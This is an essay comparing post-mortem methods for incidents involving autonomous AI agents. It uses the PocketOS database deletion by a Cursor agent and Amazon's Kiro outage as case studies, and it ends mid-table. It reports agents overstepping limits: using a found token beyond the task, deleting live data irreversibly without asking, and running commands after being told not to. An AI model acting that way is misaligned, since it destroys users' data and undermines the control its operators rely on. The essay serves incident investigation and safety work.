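# Whether checklist-attributed post-mortems suit incidents involving autonomous AI agents

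## What is a checklist-attributed post-mortem, and what are the alternatives?

A post-mortem is a written review of an incident that sets out what happened, why, and what will change. Software companies, hospitals, airlines and chemical plants all write them, under various names, hoping to make future failures rarer or milder. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on how the company runs its large online services, lists the usual contents: the incident and its impact, what staff did to limit it, the root cause or causes, and the follow-up actions to prevent a repeat.

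Here, an incident is an event that does harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes the OECD's definition of an AI incident. It covers injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment, whether an AI system causes them directly or indirectly. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is a "hazard", and investigators can study it in the same way.

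Many organisations explain an incident by looking for a control gap, which is a control that was absent, misconfigured or ineffective when the incident happened. A control is anything meant to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as a permission limit, an isolated test environment, an alarm or a person who has to approve a step. The investigator compares the incident with a fixed list of controls, marks those that were missing or failed, assigns somebody to fix them and closes the case. The result is a "checklist-attributed post-mortem", which is a descriptive label rather than an established term.

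A bulletin from a small consultancy, Tech Jack Solutions (2026), on AI agents that delete companies' live databases is a clear example of a checklist-attributed post-mortem. It maps the root cause to four entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses: mismanaged privileges, improper access control, wrong permission assignments and missing authorisation checks. It describes the problem as "a failure of access controls, not a failure of the model itself", and recommends giving agents narrower access, which may well be the right remedy. The checklist approach and its alternatives differ over whether a failure of access controls is also a sufficient explanation when the agent's own choices helped cause the incident.

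Root cause analysis (RCA) is broader than the checklist. It is a family of structured methods for tracing an incident back to causes that somebody can correct. An investigator can stop at a list of failed controls, but the trace has no natural end. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues that the "root cause" depends on where the investigator stops.

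Leveson's example is the 1995 crash of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia. The crew had asked to fly the approach that used a radio beacon named Rozo. A pilot then typed R into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Nobody disputes the request or the typed letter, but Leveson lists seven ways of linking them, including a captain who skipped the normal check with the other pilot, a computer that gave no warning, and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Each explanation is logically complete, but an investigator who picks only one leaves six possible repairs unexamined.

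The choice depends on the investigator's accident model, which is their set of assumptions about how accidents happen. These assumptions determine what evidence they collect and what looks to them like a cause. Investigators can have an accident model without noticing it.

### Three accounts of the same mistake

Suppose that on a busy evening a hospital nurse gives a patient 50 milligrams of a drug instead of the prescribed 5. The patient spends a night in intensive care and recovers.

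On the first account, the harm happened because controls failed. The ward has a bar-code scanner that should have caught the wrong vial, but the nurse did not use it. Hospital rules call for a second nurse to check the dose, and nobody did. The obvious corrective actions are to make the scan compulsory, audit the double-check and retrain the staff. This account rests on the idea that safety is a state in which as few things as possible go wrong. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2022), a white paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, calls this idea Safety-I. The account is attractive because its findings are specific and a manager can verify next week whether the scanner is in use.

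An investigator trained in systemic accident analysis, which explains accidents by the interactions among people, machines, managers and regulators, would look further. The pharmacy, say, had changed supplier, and the new vials looked the same but were ten times as concentrated. The pharmacy announced the change by email, which nurses do not read during a shift. The scanner's makers had set it to reject any label it did not recognise, so it also rejected good ones. Managers graded the ward on punctual drug rounds. Each part worked as somebody intended, and the combination caused the overdose. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that losses of this type are becoming more common and more important, and that engineers should therefore treat safety as a problem of control more than of failure. By "control" she means limits on how a system is designed, managed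 and operated, as well as alarms and approval steps.

Leveson sorts causes into three levels. In the ward, the lowest level is the overdose itself. The middle level is the conditions that led directly to it, such as the lookalike vial and the unused scanner. The top level is the reasons those conditions could exist, which were the hospital's way of handling a change of supplier and its failure to heed complaints about the scanner. Leveson expects fixes at the top level to help most, because causes there contribute to many accidents that otherwise have little in common, whereas those at the lowest level are usually specific to one accident.

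The remaining account comes from resilience engineering, which studies how work usually succeeds by adaptation. Nurses had been bypassing the scanner for months because it kept rejecting valid labels while patients waited for pain relief. The workaround got medicines to people on time, and nobody wrote a report about those evenings. Resilience engineering holds that the same habit led to the bad evening and the good ones, and that people did what seemed right given their information, time and resources. Erik Hollnagel, one of the field's best-known writers, in an interview with AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, cites his colleague David Woods's remark that "failures are the flip side of successes". Hollnagel (2017) warned in a presentation that constraining the variability of people's work to remove failures also removes some of the work that succeeds. If the scanner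 keeps rejecting valid labels, making the scan compulsory will cause late doses.

The accounts overlap more than their advocates sometimes suggest. Leveson presents her model as an extension of the failure view that still includes component failures. All three investigators would agree that the nurse did not scan the vial, but they would disagree about whether that fact explains the incident or itself needs explaining.

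*How Complex Systems Fail*, a short treatise by the physician Richard Cook, takes a harder line. It rejects attribution to a root cause as "fundamentally wrong" because an overt failure requires several faults at once. The next accident may not depend on the fault that a hospital chooses to fix after this one. That remains a problem even if a manager argues, correctly, that removing any one fault would have prevented this accident and that the scanner is the one the hospital can fix quickly.

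### What an AI agent adds

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, choosing and using tools itself. Most current agents run on a large language model, and their tools let them execute commands, read files, browse the web or use other companies' services. Ordinary automation also takes destructive actions, so comparing the two is useful.

In April 2022, engineers at the software company Atlassian ran a script to remove an obsolete app from customers' sites. The team that requested the deletion had supplied the identifiers of whole sites instead of the app's identifiers. According to Atlassian's review (2022), the deletion interface accepted either type and gave no warning. Colleagues who reviewed the script checked which interface it called and how, but not the identifiers. A trial in the test environment could not reveal the mistake because those identifiers did not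 exist there. The script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes, and some customers waited up to 14 days to get their sites back. The script did exactly what its input specified, and every "why" in the case leads to a person, a procedure or an interface.

Four years later, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was using Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task. It found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the company's live data volume at Railway, its cloud host. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reported an outage of more than 30 hours. Railway later recovered the data. Its own account, Abdelwahab's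 *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, said that the agent had no instruction to delete a database and had chosen deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated.

There were control gaps here as well. The token gave access to the entire account, far more than the work required, and the interface carried out deletions immediately with no way to undo them. But these gaps don't explain why the agent deleted the volume when it could have stopped and asked, a question that didn't arise with the Atlassian script.

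Here, an agent's judgment means how it reads its situation and chooses among the available actions when its instructions dictate neither. Judgment contributes to an incident when a different reading or choice, with the same tools and permissions, would have avoided the harm. The term does not imply consciousness. Similarly, Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" to mean observable flaws in what an agent outputs or does, without assuming that it thinks as people do. They divide these errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. In their example, an agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code (observation), or build its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one was available (decision-making).

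The PocketOS deletion shows why the distinction matters in practice. The agent may have misread what the volume was, since Abdelwahab notes that agents often fail to distinguish a live system from a test copy. Or it may have identified the volume correctly and deleted it anyway. Clearer labelling of live data would help in the first case but do little in the second. When Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that "you never asked me to delete anything" and that it should have asked first. This reply is weak evidence of what drove the deletion, because the model produced it on request after the event, even though it sounds like an account of a knowingly bad decision. Ezell and colleagues point out that even an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it acts, does not always match the reasoning behind the action.

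Atlassian promised "soft deletes", which stay reversible for a time, across all its systems. Railway gave its interface a 48-hour window for undoing deletions. The script and the agent therefore led to nearly the same corrective action. This similarity is a strength, since the action limits the damage whoever or whatever issues the command, but it also means that nobody could tell from the repairs alone which incident involved a choice.

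Descriptions of agent incidents already differ in this way. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), whose text is AI-generated, classes the event as an AI incident because of the agent's "autonomous decision". Tech Jack Solutions blames access controls, not the model, for deletions of this type. Crane blamed an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it builds the means to make them safe, rather than one bad agent or one bad interface, which is close to the systemic account. An insurance proposal, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), would have investigators consider most of these explanations together by examining the inputs the agent received, its intermediate decisions, and what the product's design led users to believe about its role and limits. It treats aviation as the standard because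 investigators there nearly always study the organisational decisions behind a technical failure.

### Four tests of learning

Completing every action item in a post-mortem shows that people did some work, but it does not show that they learned anything. Google has senior engineers review each draft and ask, among other things, whether the root cause is deep enough and the action plan appropriate. These questions are sensible, but a reviewer can answer them from the document alone. The four tests below go further and are ordered from easiest to hardest to apply.

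**Does the post-mortem explain the event?** A good explanation accounts for why the people and any agent involved acted as they did, given the information they had. It should also support the prediction that changing the factor it names would change the outcome. Atlassian's review does well here, partly by luck, because the same script had already run on 30 sites with the correct identifiers and removed only the app. "The nurse did not scan the vial" does less well until somebody adds why nurses on that ward don't scan.

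**Do the corrective actions change anything?** Someone has to carry them out, and they have to lower the chance or the harm of later incidents. An action can be completed without doing so, as when staff attend a training course but don't remember it. In a November follow-up, seven months after the outage, Atlassian (2022) reported that it had cut the number of services able to execute deletions, but delayed deletion of whole sites was still an "upcoming" control. This is useful evidence on whether the work was getting done, but to learn whether the control limits harm, engineers would have to delete something on purpose and time the recovery.

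**Do they also cover incidents that look different?** The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, whom Leveson quotes, held that if an extra safety measure had removed the "root cause" of an accident, another cause would very likely have triggered it at another time. Leveson illustrates this with the 1984 Bhopal gas disaster. After years of cost cutting, the plant had shut off refrigeration, postponed maintenance and reduced its workforce, so something else would have set off the leak even if a worker had not left out a disk when washing pipes. Railway's undo window protects against every deletion through that interface, whether by an agent, a script or a tired engineer. It doesn't protect against an agent that finds the same token and uses it to publish customer records. Changing how agents behave when a task gets stuck might prevent both, if someone can make that change and show that it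 holds.

**Do similar incidents recur less?** Good evidence that post-mortems reduce recurrence is scarce. Google says "with confidence" that it has fewer outages because of its post-mortem culture, but the chapter offers no figures and no comparison. Incident counts are hard to interpret because serious incidents are rare, staff report more when they feel safer doing so, and the amount of work changes. If a company runs ten times as many agent tasks as last year and has twice as many incidents, its rate per task has fallen by 80 per cent. The answer also depends on what counts as similar. The Atlassian and PocketOS deletions count as a recurrence if the category is "deletion with no undo", but they have little in common if the category is "an agent took a drastic step that nobody requested".

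## How does control-gap attribution work, and what does it do well?

An investigator looking for control gaps starts with a timeline of events, noting which log or witness supports each entry. The investigator then lists the controls that should have kept the first event from leading to harm, based on company policy, an industry standard or their own experience. The choice of source matters because investigators only mark a control as missing if they expected it to be there.

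The investigator then gives each control a status. "Absent" means nobody had put it in place. "Failed" means it was in place but didn't work, like an alarm that stays silent. "Bypassed" means events went around it, as when the nurse in the earlier example gave the drug without using the scanner. For each control that was absent, failed or bypassed, the investigator asks whether it would otherwise have stopped the harm. If so, the investigator lists it in the findings with a fix, a responsible person and usually a deadline.

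### Barriers, cheese and bowties

Control-gap attribution comes from barrier analysis, which safety engineers developed in the 1960s and 1970s, partly for the American nuclear programme. They treated an accident as a hazard reaching something vulnerable. The hazard was originally a form of energy, such as an electric current or a falling load, and a barrier was anything that kept it away from people, such as insulation, a guard rail or a rule about where to stand. In a software incident, the hazard might be the power to delete, and the vulnerable thing might be a customer's data.

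The best-known illustration of the idea comes from a 2000 article in the *BMJ*, in which the British psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes that open, close and move, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices briefly line up. Some holes come from "active failures", the slips and rule-breaking of people in direct contact with the work. Others come from "latent conditions" that designers and managers created earlier, such as understaffing or an alarm that nobody trusts. Reason thought latent conditions were the better target because managers can find them before an accident. A post-mortem that records only which slices had holes leaves out this part of his argument.

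A bowtie diagram adds the order of events. The knot in the middle is the moment when people lose control of the hazard. Threats that could cause this fan out on the left, and possible consequences fan out on the right. Preventive controls sit on the lines between the threats and the knot, and controls that limit the damage sit on the lines between the knot and the consequences. Oil companies took up the diagram in the 1990s, mostly for planning, but an investigator can also cross out the controls that failed on the same diagram after an incident.

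### The counterfactual test

The fourth step is a counterfactual test of whether a control would have stopped the harm. A control C passes the test for a harm H if H would not have occurred had C worked.

Suppose a harm happens only if several controls in a row all fail. Each control then passes the test of whether the harm would have been prevented if that control had held. Since the same statement is true of every control, it gives no basis for calling one a bigger cause than another. Ranking the controls requires outside information, such as how reliably each would work next time or how many other incidents it would catch. Process engineers estimate some of these figures for each layer of protection, and hospitals grade corrective actions by strength.

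Five days after the PocketOS deletion, the web developer Lushbinary published *AI Agent Production Guardrails* (2026), which listed ten guardrails, from narrowly limited access tokens to backups that nobody can alter, and said they would have prevented the loss. All ten may well pass the test, but that doesn't help a small company that can afford only two of them this month decide which two to choose.

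The test can also rule out every gap. If an agent could find two full-access tokens in different files, removing either one would leave the other, so neither would pass on its own. The result also depends on how H is worded. An undo button passes if H is "the permanent loss of the data", but not if H is "the deletion of the database".

The test does not limit C to controls. "Had the agent asked before deleting, the data would have survived" has the same form and is just as true. In a checklist-attributed post-mortem, the investigator leaves out the agent's choice two steps earlier, when writing the list of things to check.

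### The lists in use for AI agents

The most prominent list for AI agents comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a volunteer community best known for ranking web security risks. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten categories, coded ASI01 to ASI10, and matches most of them to a real incident. Several involve attackers who hijack an agent's goal with hidden instructions, poison its memory, tamper with components it loads, or forge messages between agents. Others can arise without an attacker, such as misuse of legitimate tools, abuse of credentials, and false signals that spread through automated systems.

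The PocketOS incident fits at least three of the ten risks. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises ASI02 as agents misusing legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs, and ASI03 as agents reusing, escalating or leaking inherited access. Both apply because the PocketOS agent sent a legitimate command with somebody else's token. ASI10, "Rogue Agents", arguably applies too. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe it in terms of misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, and it comes closest to covering an agent's judgment. But its remedies, as summarised by the security vendor Aikido, are still controls: strict governance, sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment), behaviour monitoring and kill switches. An investigator who files a deletion under ASI10 records that the agent acted on its own initiative,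 but still has to find out why.

OWASP also tracks incidents in periodic round-ups. The one for April to June 2026 covers six selected cases and advises defenders to restrict agents' tools and credentials, record where inputs came from, and monitor what agents do. The round-up for July to September assigns each entry to categories in the agentic list and in a separate list for applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) says the 2026 edition of that second list draws on research into thousands of real incidents. A public index, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, has more than 7,000 entries mapped to both lists and to two other frameworks. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has published a smaller mapping of ten incidents, prepared with AI assistance. It is a reasonably typical example of such mappings, but it isn't evidence that the causes it assigns are the right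 ones.

### PocketOS, control by control

The fullest account of the PocketOS deletion is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane. He wrote it the day after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything.

The agent encountered the mismatched credentials on a Friday afternoon in "staging", a test copy of the company's system. It used a token from a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains through Railway's command-line tool. The agent deleted the live volume with a single request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send commands to the host. Within ten minutes, Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who replied, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible."

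On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He put PocketOS back online from a three-month-old backup and wrote, accurately at the time, that every reservation since then was lost. Five days later, Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane and Railway both said the data had been recovered. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*, the restoration took about an hour and used a separate set of disaster backups. If that is right, customers waited for an answer far longer than the repair took.

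Press accounts differ in ways that affect the findings. Cursor is a separate company from Anthropic, which made the model the agent ran on, but Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrote that Anthropic operates Cursor. An investigator who relied on Mallett would assign Cursor's repairs to Anthropic. Accounts of the credential also differ. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* calls it a "root API token", as though PocketOS had knowingly left such a powerful credential exposed. Crane says that he made it for domains and that Railway gave no warning of its wider powers. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says that it had access to the whole account. These descriptions fit a single token that could do far more than its owner realised.

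A control table for the incident might look like this. The first five controls belong on the left side of a bowtie diagram centered on the deletion, and the next three on the right.

| Expected control | State on 24 April | Had it worked | Fix and owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule against destructive actions | Failed, or absent for this type of action | No deletion | Cursor and PocketOS: enforce the rule outside the prompt |
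| Cursor's guardrail for commands that damage live systems | Did not stop the request | No deletion | Cursor: find out why and repair it |
| Tokens kept where the agent cannot read them | Absent | No deletion, unless it found another token | PocketOS: remove stored tokens |
| Token limited to its purpose | Absent: it covered the whole account | No deletion, if the limit excluded deleting volumes | Railway: make access levels clearer (promised) |
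| Confirmation before a volume is deleted | Absent from the API | No deletion, if the agent could not confirm by itself | Railway: Crane's demand |
| 48-hour undo | Absent from the API, present in the dashboard | Deletion, but a quick recovery | Railway: extend it to the API (done) |
| Backups that survive the deletion | Disputed | Deletion, but less data at risk | Railway: delay deletion of backups (done) |
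| Prompt answer about recovery | Absent for more than 30 hours | Deletion, but a shorter outage | Railway: publish recovery times (Crane's demand) |
| **No control listed: why did the agent choose to delete?** | **Unknown** | **No deletion, had it stopped and asked** | **None** |

Some of these entries, including the one for the written rule, took more judgment than the table shows. In its reply to Crane after the event, the agent quoted an instruction never to run destructive or irreversible "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The agent called the deletion far worse than the examples in the rule, which is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose. Crane says the agent broke the rule, but an investigator who read it literally could mark the control as absent for databases. Rewording the rule would be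 a natural fix if it didn't cover databases, but probably a useless one if the agent broke a rule that already did.

The backups are another example. Crane, citing Railway's documentation, says Railway kept them inside the volume they were meant to protect, so both were lost together. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups *look* unavailable. Both accounts could be consistent with what the customer saw on the screen.

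They disagree more sharply about tokens. Crane says every Railway token is in effect a master key that can't be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists narrower types, including one for a single project that a customer can limit to one environment, and says that "the right scope existed" but was hard to find. If Crane had picked that type to manage the domains of his live services, it would presumably have covered the live environment. If he is right that no token could exclude particular operations, it could still have deleted the live volume. Railway's preferred control may therefore fail the counterfactual test in the case that prompted it, although a token restricted to domain changes would pass easily.

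An investigator can fill in the first eight rows from documentation, settings and a few interviews. For the last row, the agent's choice, the only evidence is the command it sent and its later reply to Crane, which said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This would suggest that the agent misread the situation rather than knowingly risked live data, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* rightly urged caution about details that come from the chatbot itself. Even if the agent did make that guess, it does not explain why deleting *any* volume seemed a reasonable response to mismatched credentials.

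*The Postmortem Template With No Row for the Model's Inference*, an essay by a practitioner, describes an outage in which an agent read the instructions for a stuck queue, decided that the symptoms matched a different fault, and ran the recovery script for that fault. The review template had no row for the agent's inference, and the engineer filling in the "root cause" field hesitated, then wrote that the instructions were incorrect, although they were fine. The team resolved to tighten the wording and add a confirmation prompt. The essay calls both changes useless against an agent that had misdiagnosed the problem. That seems too harsh on the prompt, which would at least have given a person a chance to object.

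The essay proposes four extra fields: what the agent inferred, what it should have inferred, which signal it missed, and what change to its information or tools would have led it to the right conclusion. For PocketOS, the entries might say that the agent inferred the volume belonged to staging, that it should have inferred the volume held live data, that it did not check where else the volume was in use, and that Railway's API should return a volume's environment before accepting a deletion. The last entry is a concrete repair that is not among the eight controls. But it depends on the first entry, which the essay says to copy word for word from the agent's trace, the running record of its steps. Crane's account contains the agent's explanation from after the deletion but no trace from before it.

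### What the method does well

The main advantage of control-gap attribution is speed. Railway extended its undo window to the API within the week, without having to settle what the agent had been doing. Discussing Cursor's written rule, Crane made the general point that instructions to a model are advice, so enforcement has to sit in the token system and the API, where it doesn't depend on how the model interprets them. A company with customers waiting at rental counters needs a fix that works whatever the reason for the agent's behaviour more urgently than it needs a better explanation of that behaviour.

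The findings are also easy to assign and check. Each of the eight gaps has an owner who can act on it, even if that owner disputes the blame. An auditor can test the undo window by creating a spare volume, deleting it through the API and trying to recover it. An action item such as "the agent should be more careful" is much harder to test, so a manager will struggle to know when to close it.

A loss at Railway eleven days earlier suggests how useful even a crude version of the method can be. In a thread on the company's forum, *Postgress volume lost*, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. That reply contains everything in the sixth row of the PocketOS table except a fix and an owner. If Railway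 had treated the difference between the API and the dashboard as a gap after the first loss and closed it promptly, the second loss would have been only a nuisance. But the employee described the difference as documented behaviour, and a feature that works as documented doesn't look like a missing control unless "undo" is on the list of expected controls.

Standard categories let an organisation compare incidents and notice when the same kind keeps happening. Crane's account includes several earlier cases of Cursor's agent acting against explicit instructions. In one, from December 2025, a user told the agent not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed that to a bug in the feature meant to restrain the agent. Together, the cases are a good argument against relying on instructions alone, even though nobody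 has shown that the agent went wrong for the same reason each time.

Large collections of incidents need more caution. According to SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*, one of the main cases in an OWASP incident report is a breach of Mexican government agencies by attackers who used chatbots to plan and automate their work. That case belongs in a survey of AI security, but it has little in common with an agent that deletes its own user's data while trying to help. A count that includes both reflects missing controls more than how agents behave.

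### A disputed attribution at Amazon

Several factors pass the counterfactual test at once, so people with different interests can each name a different one and be right. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026) reported that an AI agent had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Four people familiar with the matter said that in mid-December engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system that shows customers their cloud costs. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees added that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which such a change would normally require.

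Amazon confirmed the outage but publicly attributed it to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said a role, meaning a set of permissions, had been too broad, and the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. The outage affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer enquired about it. Amazon still made peer review compulsory for access to live systems.

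Amazon's reply also called the claim of a second outage "entirely false". GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* later added a spokesperson's clarification that the second event had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS. The denial was therefore about where in the company the incident happened, which a reader of the original reply could easily have missed.

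Both sides' facts about the December outage are compatible. Kiro could not have deleted the environment if its role had been narrower, and the broad role would have done no harm that day if Kiro had chosen differently. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* granted that a person could have made the same error but pointed out that no person did. Amazon's argument is a good reason to fix the role, since the fix covers both people and agents. To support "not AI", Amazon would also need a comparison with how often engineers with the same access delete a whole environment when they face the same fault. Amazon told the *Financial Times* that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the report gives no figures.

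Amazon classifies the incident as an access-control error. *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classifies it as an AI system malfunction and calls Kiro's changes "unauthorized". That word is doubtful, because by both sides' accounts Kiro had the permissions it used. The entry is AI-generated, like the monitor's PocketOS entry, and does not represent the OECD's official view. A count of agent failures based on company statements would omit this outage, even though the monitor includes it.

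A similar argument followed in March, after four serious incidents in a week on Amazon's retail website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that an internal document had first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that the phrase had disappeared before the meeting about them. Amazon answered that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon also said, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. On Amazon's description, a current wiki page, a more sceptical engineer, tighter limits on the change or an agent that checked the page's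 age could each have prevented the trouble, but only the last would have led anyone to examine the agent.

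## What does a systemic analysis find that a list of controls misses?

An investigator working from a list of controls could mark the outdated wiki page in Amazon's March incident as a failed control and stop there. An investigator doing a systemic analysis would also ask whose job it was to keep the page current, whether the engineer or the agent could have seen how old it was, and whether people on that team normally followed an agent's advice without checking it. These questions are about how the company works on ordinary days, which is where the systemic school thinks most serious accidents start.

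### How safe practices wear away

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, examined court reports on disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. He argued that the organisations had moved gradually towards an accident as they tried to save money in a competitive market, and that the disasters were not simply coincidences of independent failures.

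Jens Rasmussen pictures work as taking place within three boundaries. Beyond one, the company goes bankrupt; beyond another, staff have more work than they will put up with; and beyond the last, the work is no longer safe. Managers look for cheaper ways to do the job and staff look for easier ones, so both move away from their own boundary and towards the boundary of safety. People try small variations all the time and keep the ones that save money or effort, so nobody has to decide to take a risk. A safety campaign pushes the other way, but only while somebody keeps it going.

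Several layers of defence make this drift harder to notice. If a plant has four safeguards and somebody skips one, nothing happens, so they learn that skipping it is fine. But whether that shortcut is safe depends on which shortcuts people in other departments are taking, and the departments can't see one another's. In Rasmussen's diagram of the Zeebrugge accident, separate lines lead to the capsizing from the ship's design, the berths, the cargo, the passenger numbers, the timetable and the crew's working habits. Different people made the decisions behind these factors at different times, each for a local reason.

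Rasmussen points out that workers almost never follow instructions to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by "working to rule". An investigator who fills in a control table by looking for broken rules after an accident will therefore nearly always find one. The finding will be accurate, but the same rule might also have been broken on the previous hundred days, when nothing went wrong.

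Rasmussen's mechanism is more convincing than his evidence for it, because he reasons backwards from disasters without comparing them with companies that faced the same pressures and had no accident. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift, which confirms that the forces he describes would cause it. An investigator would still need a history of a particular company's decisions to establish whether that company drifted.

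The AcciMap is a chart for recording such a history. It has six levels, with government at the top, then regulators, local government, company management, the actions of people and machines, and the equipment and surroundings. The investigator places each decision or event at its level and draws arrows to whatever it influenced. In Rasmussen's example, a truck carrying dangerous goods leaves a snowy road, its tank ruptures, and oil runs into a drinking-water supply. The chart includes the driver's speed and the strength of the tank, which would probably be on a checklist too. But it also has arrows leading down from decisions people made in the normal course of their jobs, about the road-maintenance budget, the haulage company's schedules and the rules on which roads such trucks may use.

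### Accidents as a problem of control

Leveson's model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), uses a similar hierarchy but gives more attention to how engineers designed and built the system. In STAMP, safety depends on enforcing constraints, such as "the pressure in the reactor must never exceed this value". An accident happens when the people and machines responsible for a constraint don't enforce it adequately, even if no part has broken. In *Safety III* (2020), Leveson defended this approach against Hollnagel's.

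The basic unit is a feedback loop. A controller, which can be a person, a program or a management team, gives commands to a process and receives information back. It chooses its commands using a "process model", meaning its picture of the state the process is in. If the feedback is wrong, late or missing, the picture drifts away from reality, and a command that looks sensible to the controller can be dangerous. Leveson, in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, distinguishes four kinds of unsafe control action:

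- giving a command that creates a hazard, such as deleting live data;
- failing to give a necessary one, such as a request for confirmation;
- giving a command too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- continuing one for too long or stopping it too soon, as when a permission stays in force after the work that needed it has ended.

That analysis covers an explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, on 3 June 2014. Operators were restarting a reactor after a short stop to replace its catalyst. They warmed it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. An automatic system closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which burns off waste gas, and this trapped the gas as well. The pressure then rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded. Leveson stresses that the protective equipment worked as its designers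 intended.

The operators had reasons for turning up the heat when the reactor was already too hot, though it looks like plain error. They thought the reactor was starting too slowly, no instrument showed them how fast the temperature was rising, and they expected alarms and pressure swings during a restart. They also believed, as the plant's designers did, that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed. Nobody repeated the tests, although Leveson notes that the change had already led to similar incidents at other Shell sites.

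A good checklist would have caught part of this, such as the shortage of temperature sensors. Chemical companies also generally have a procedure for reviewing changes, which Shell did not use effectively. The mistaken belief about the catalyst is harder to put on a list, because people don't think of a shared assumption as a control. Leveson could not fully explain the belief either, because the official report she worked from left gaps. She asked whether Shell's safety records included the earlier incidents and, if so, whether the people at Moerdijk did not look or thought the information didn't apply to them.

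### PocketOS as a set of controllers

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is Leveson's procedure for investigating an accident with STAMP. Applying it to the PocketOS deletion shows roughly what it adds to the control table and how much an outsider cannot fill in.

**Hazard and constraint.** The investigator first defines the loss, which here was the booking data and the rental companies' ability to serve their customers. The hazard was that someone or something could permanently delete live data without knowing it was live. The matching constraint is that no permanent deletion may happen until the party ordering it has confirmed what the data is. A confirmation step, an undo window or an agent that checks first could each help to enforce this constraint, and its wording doesn't favour any of them.

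The next step is to diagram the control structure, which shows who directs whom. Anthropic trained the model, and Cursor built the agent around it and wrote the agent's rules and guardrails. PocketOS gave the agent its task and kept the access tokens. The agent sent commands to Railway's API, which acted on the storage volume. Railway's managers decided how the API behaved, and its support staff heard from customers when something went wrong. An investigator would also have to ask whether any regulator or insurer set terms for these companies.

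The physical events included no failure at the level of the volume, because the API worked as documented. Moerdijk was similar in this respect.

The investigator then works upwards from the controller nearest the process, recording each controller's responsibility, what it did or failed to do, and why that seemed reasonable at the time. The responsibilities below are an interpretation of the published accounts, and a real investigation would have to confirm them with each company.

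| Controller | Responsibility | Unsafe action or omission | Possible reason | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Finish the task within its instructions | Deleted the volume and did not ask first | Said afterwards that it had guessed only staging was affected | What it had read about the volume, and whether it considered asking |
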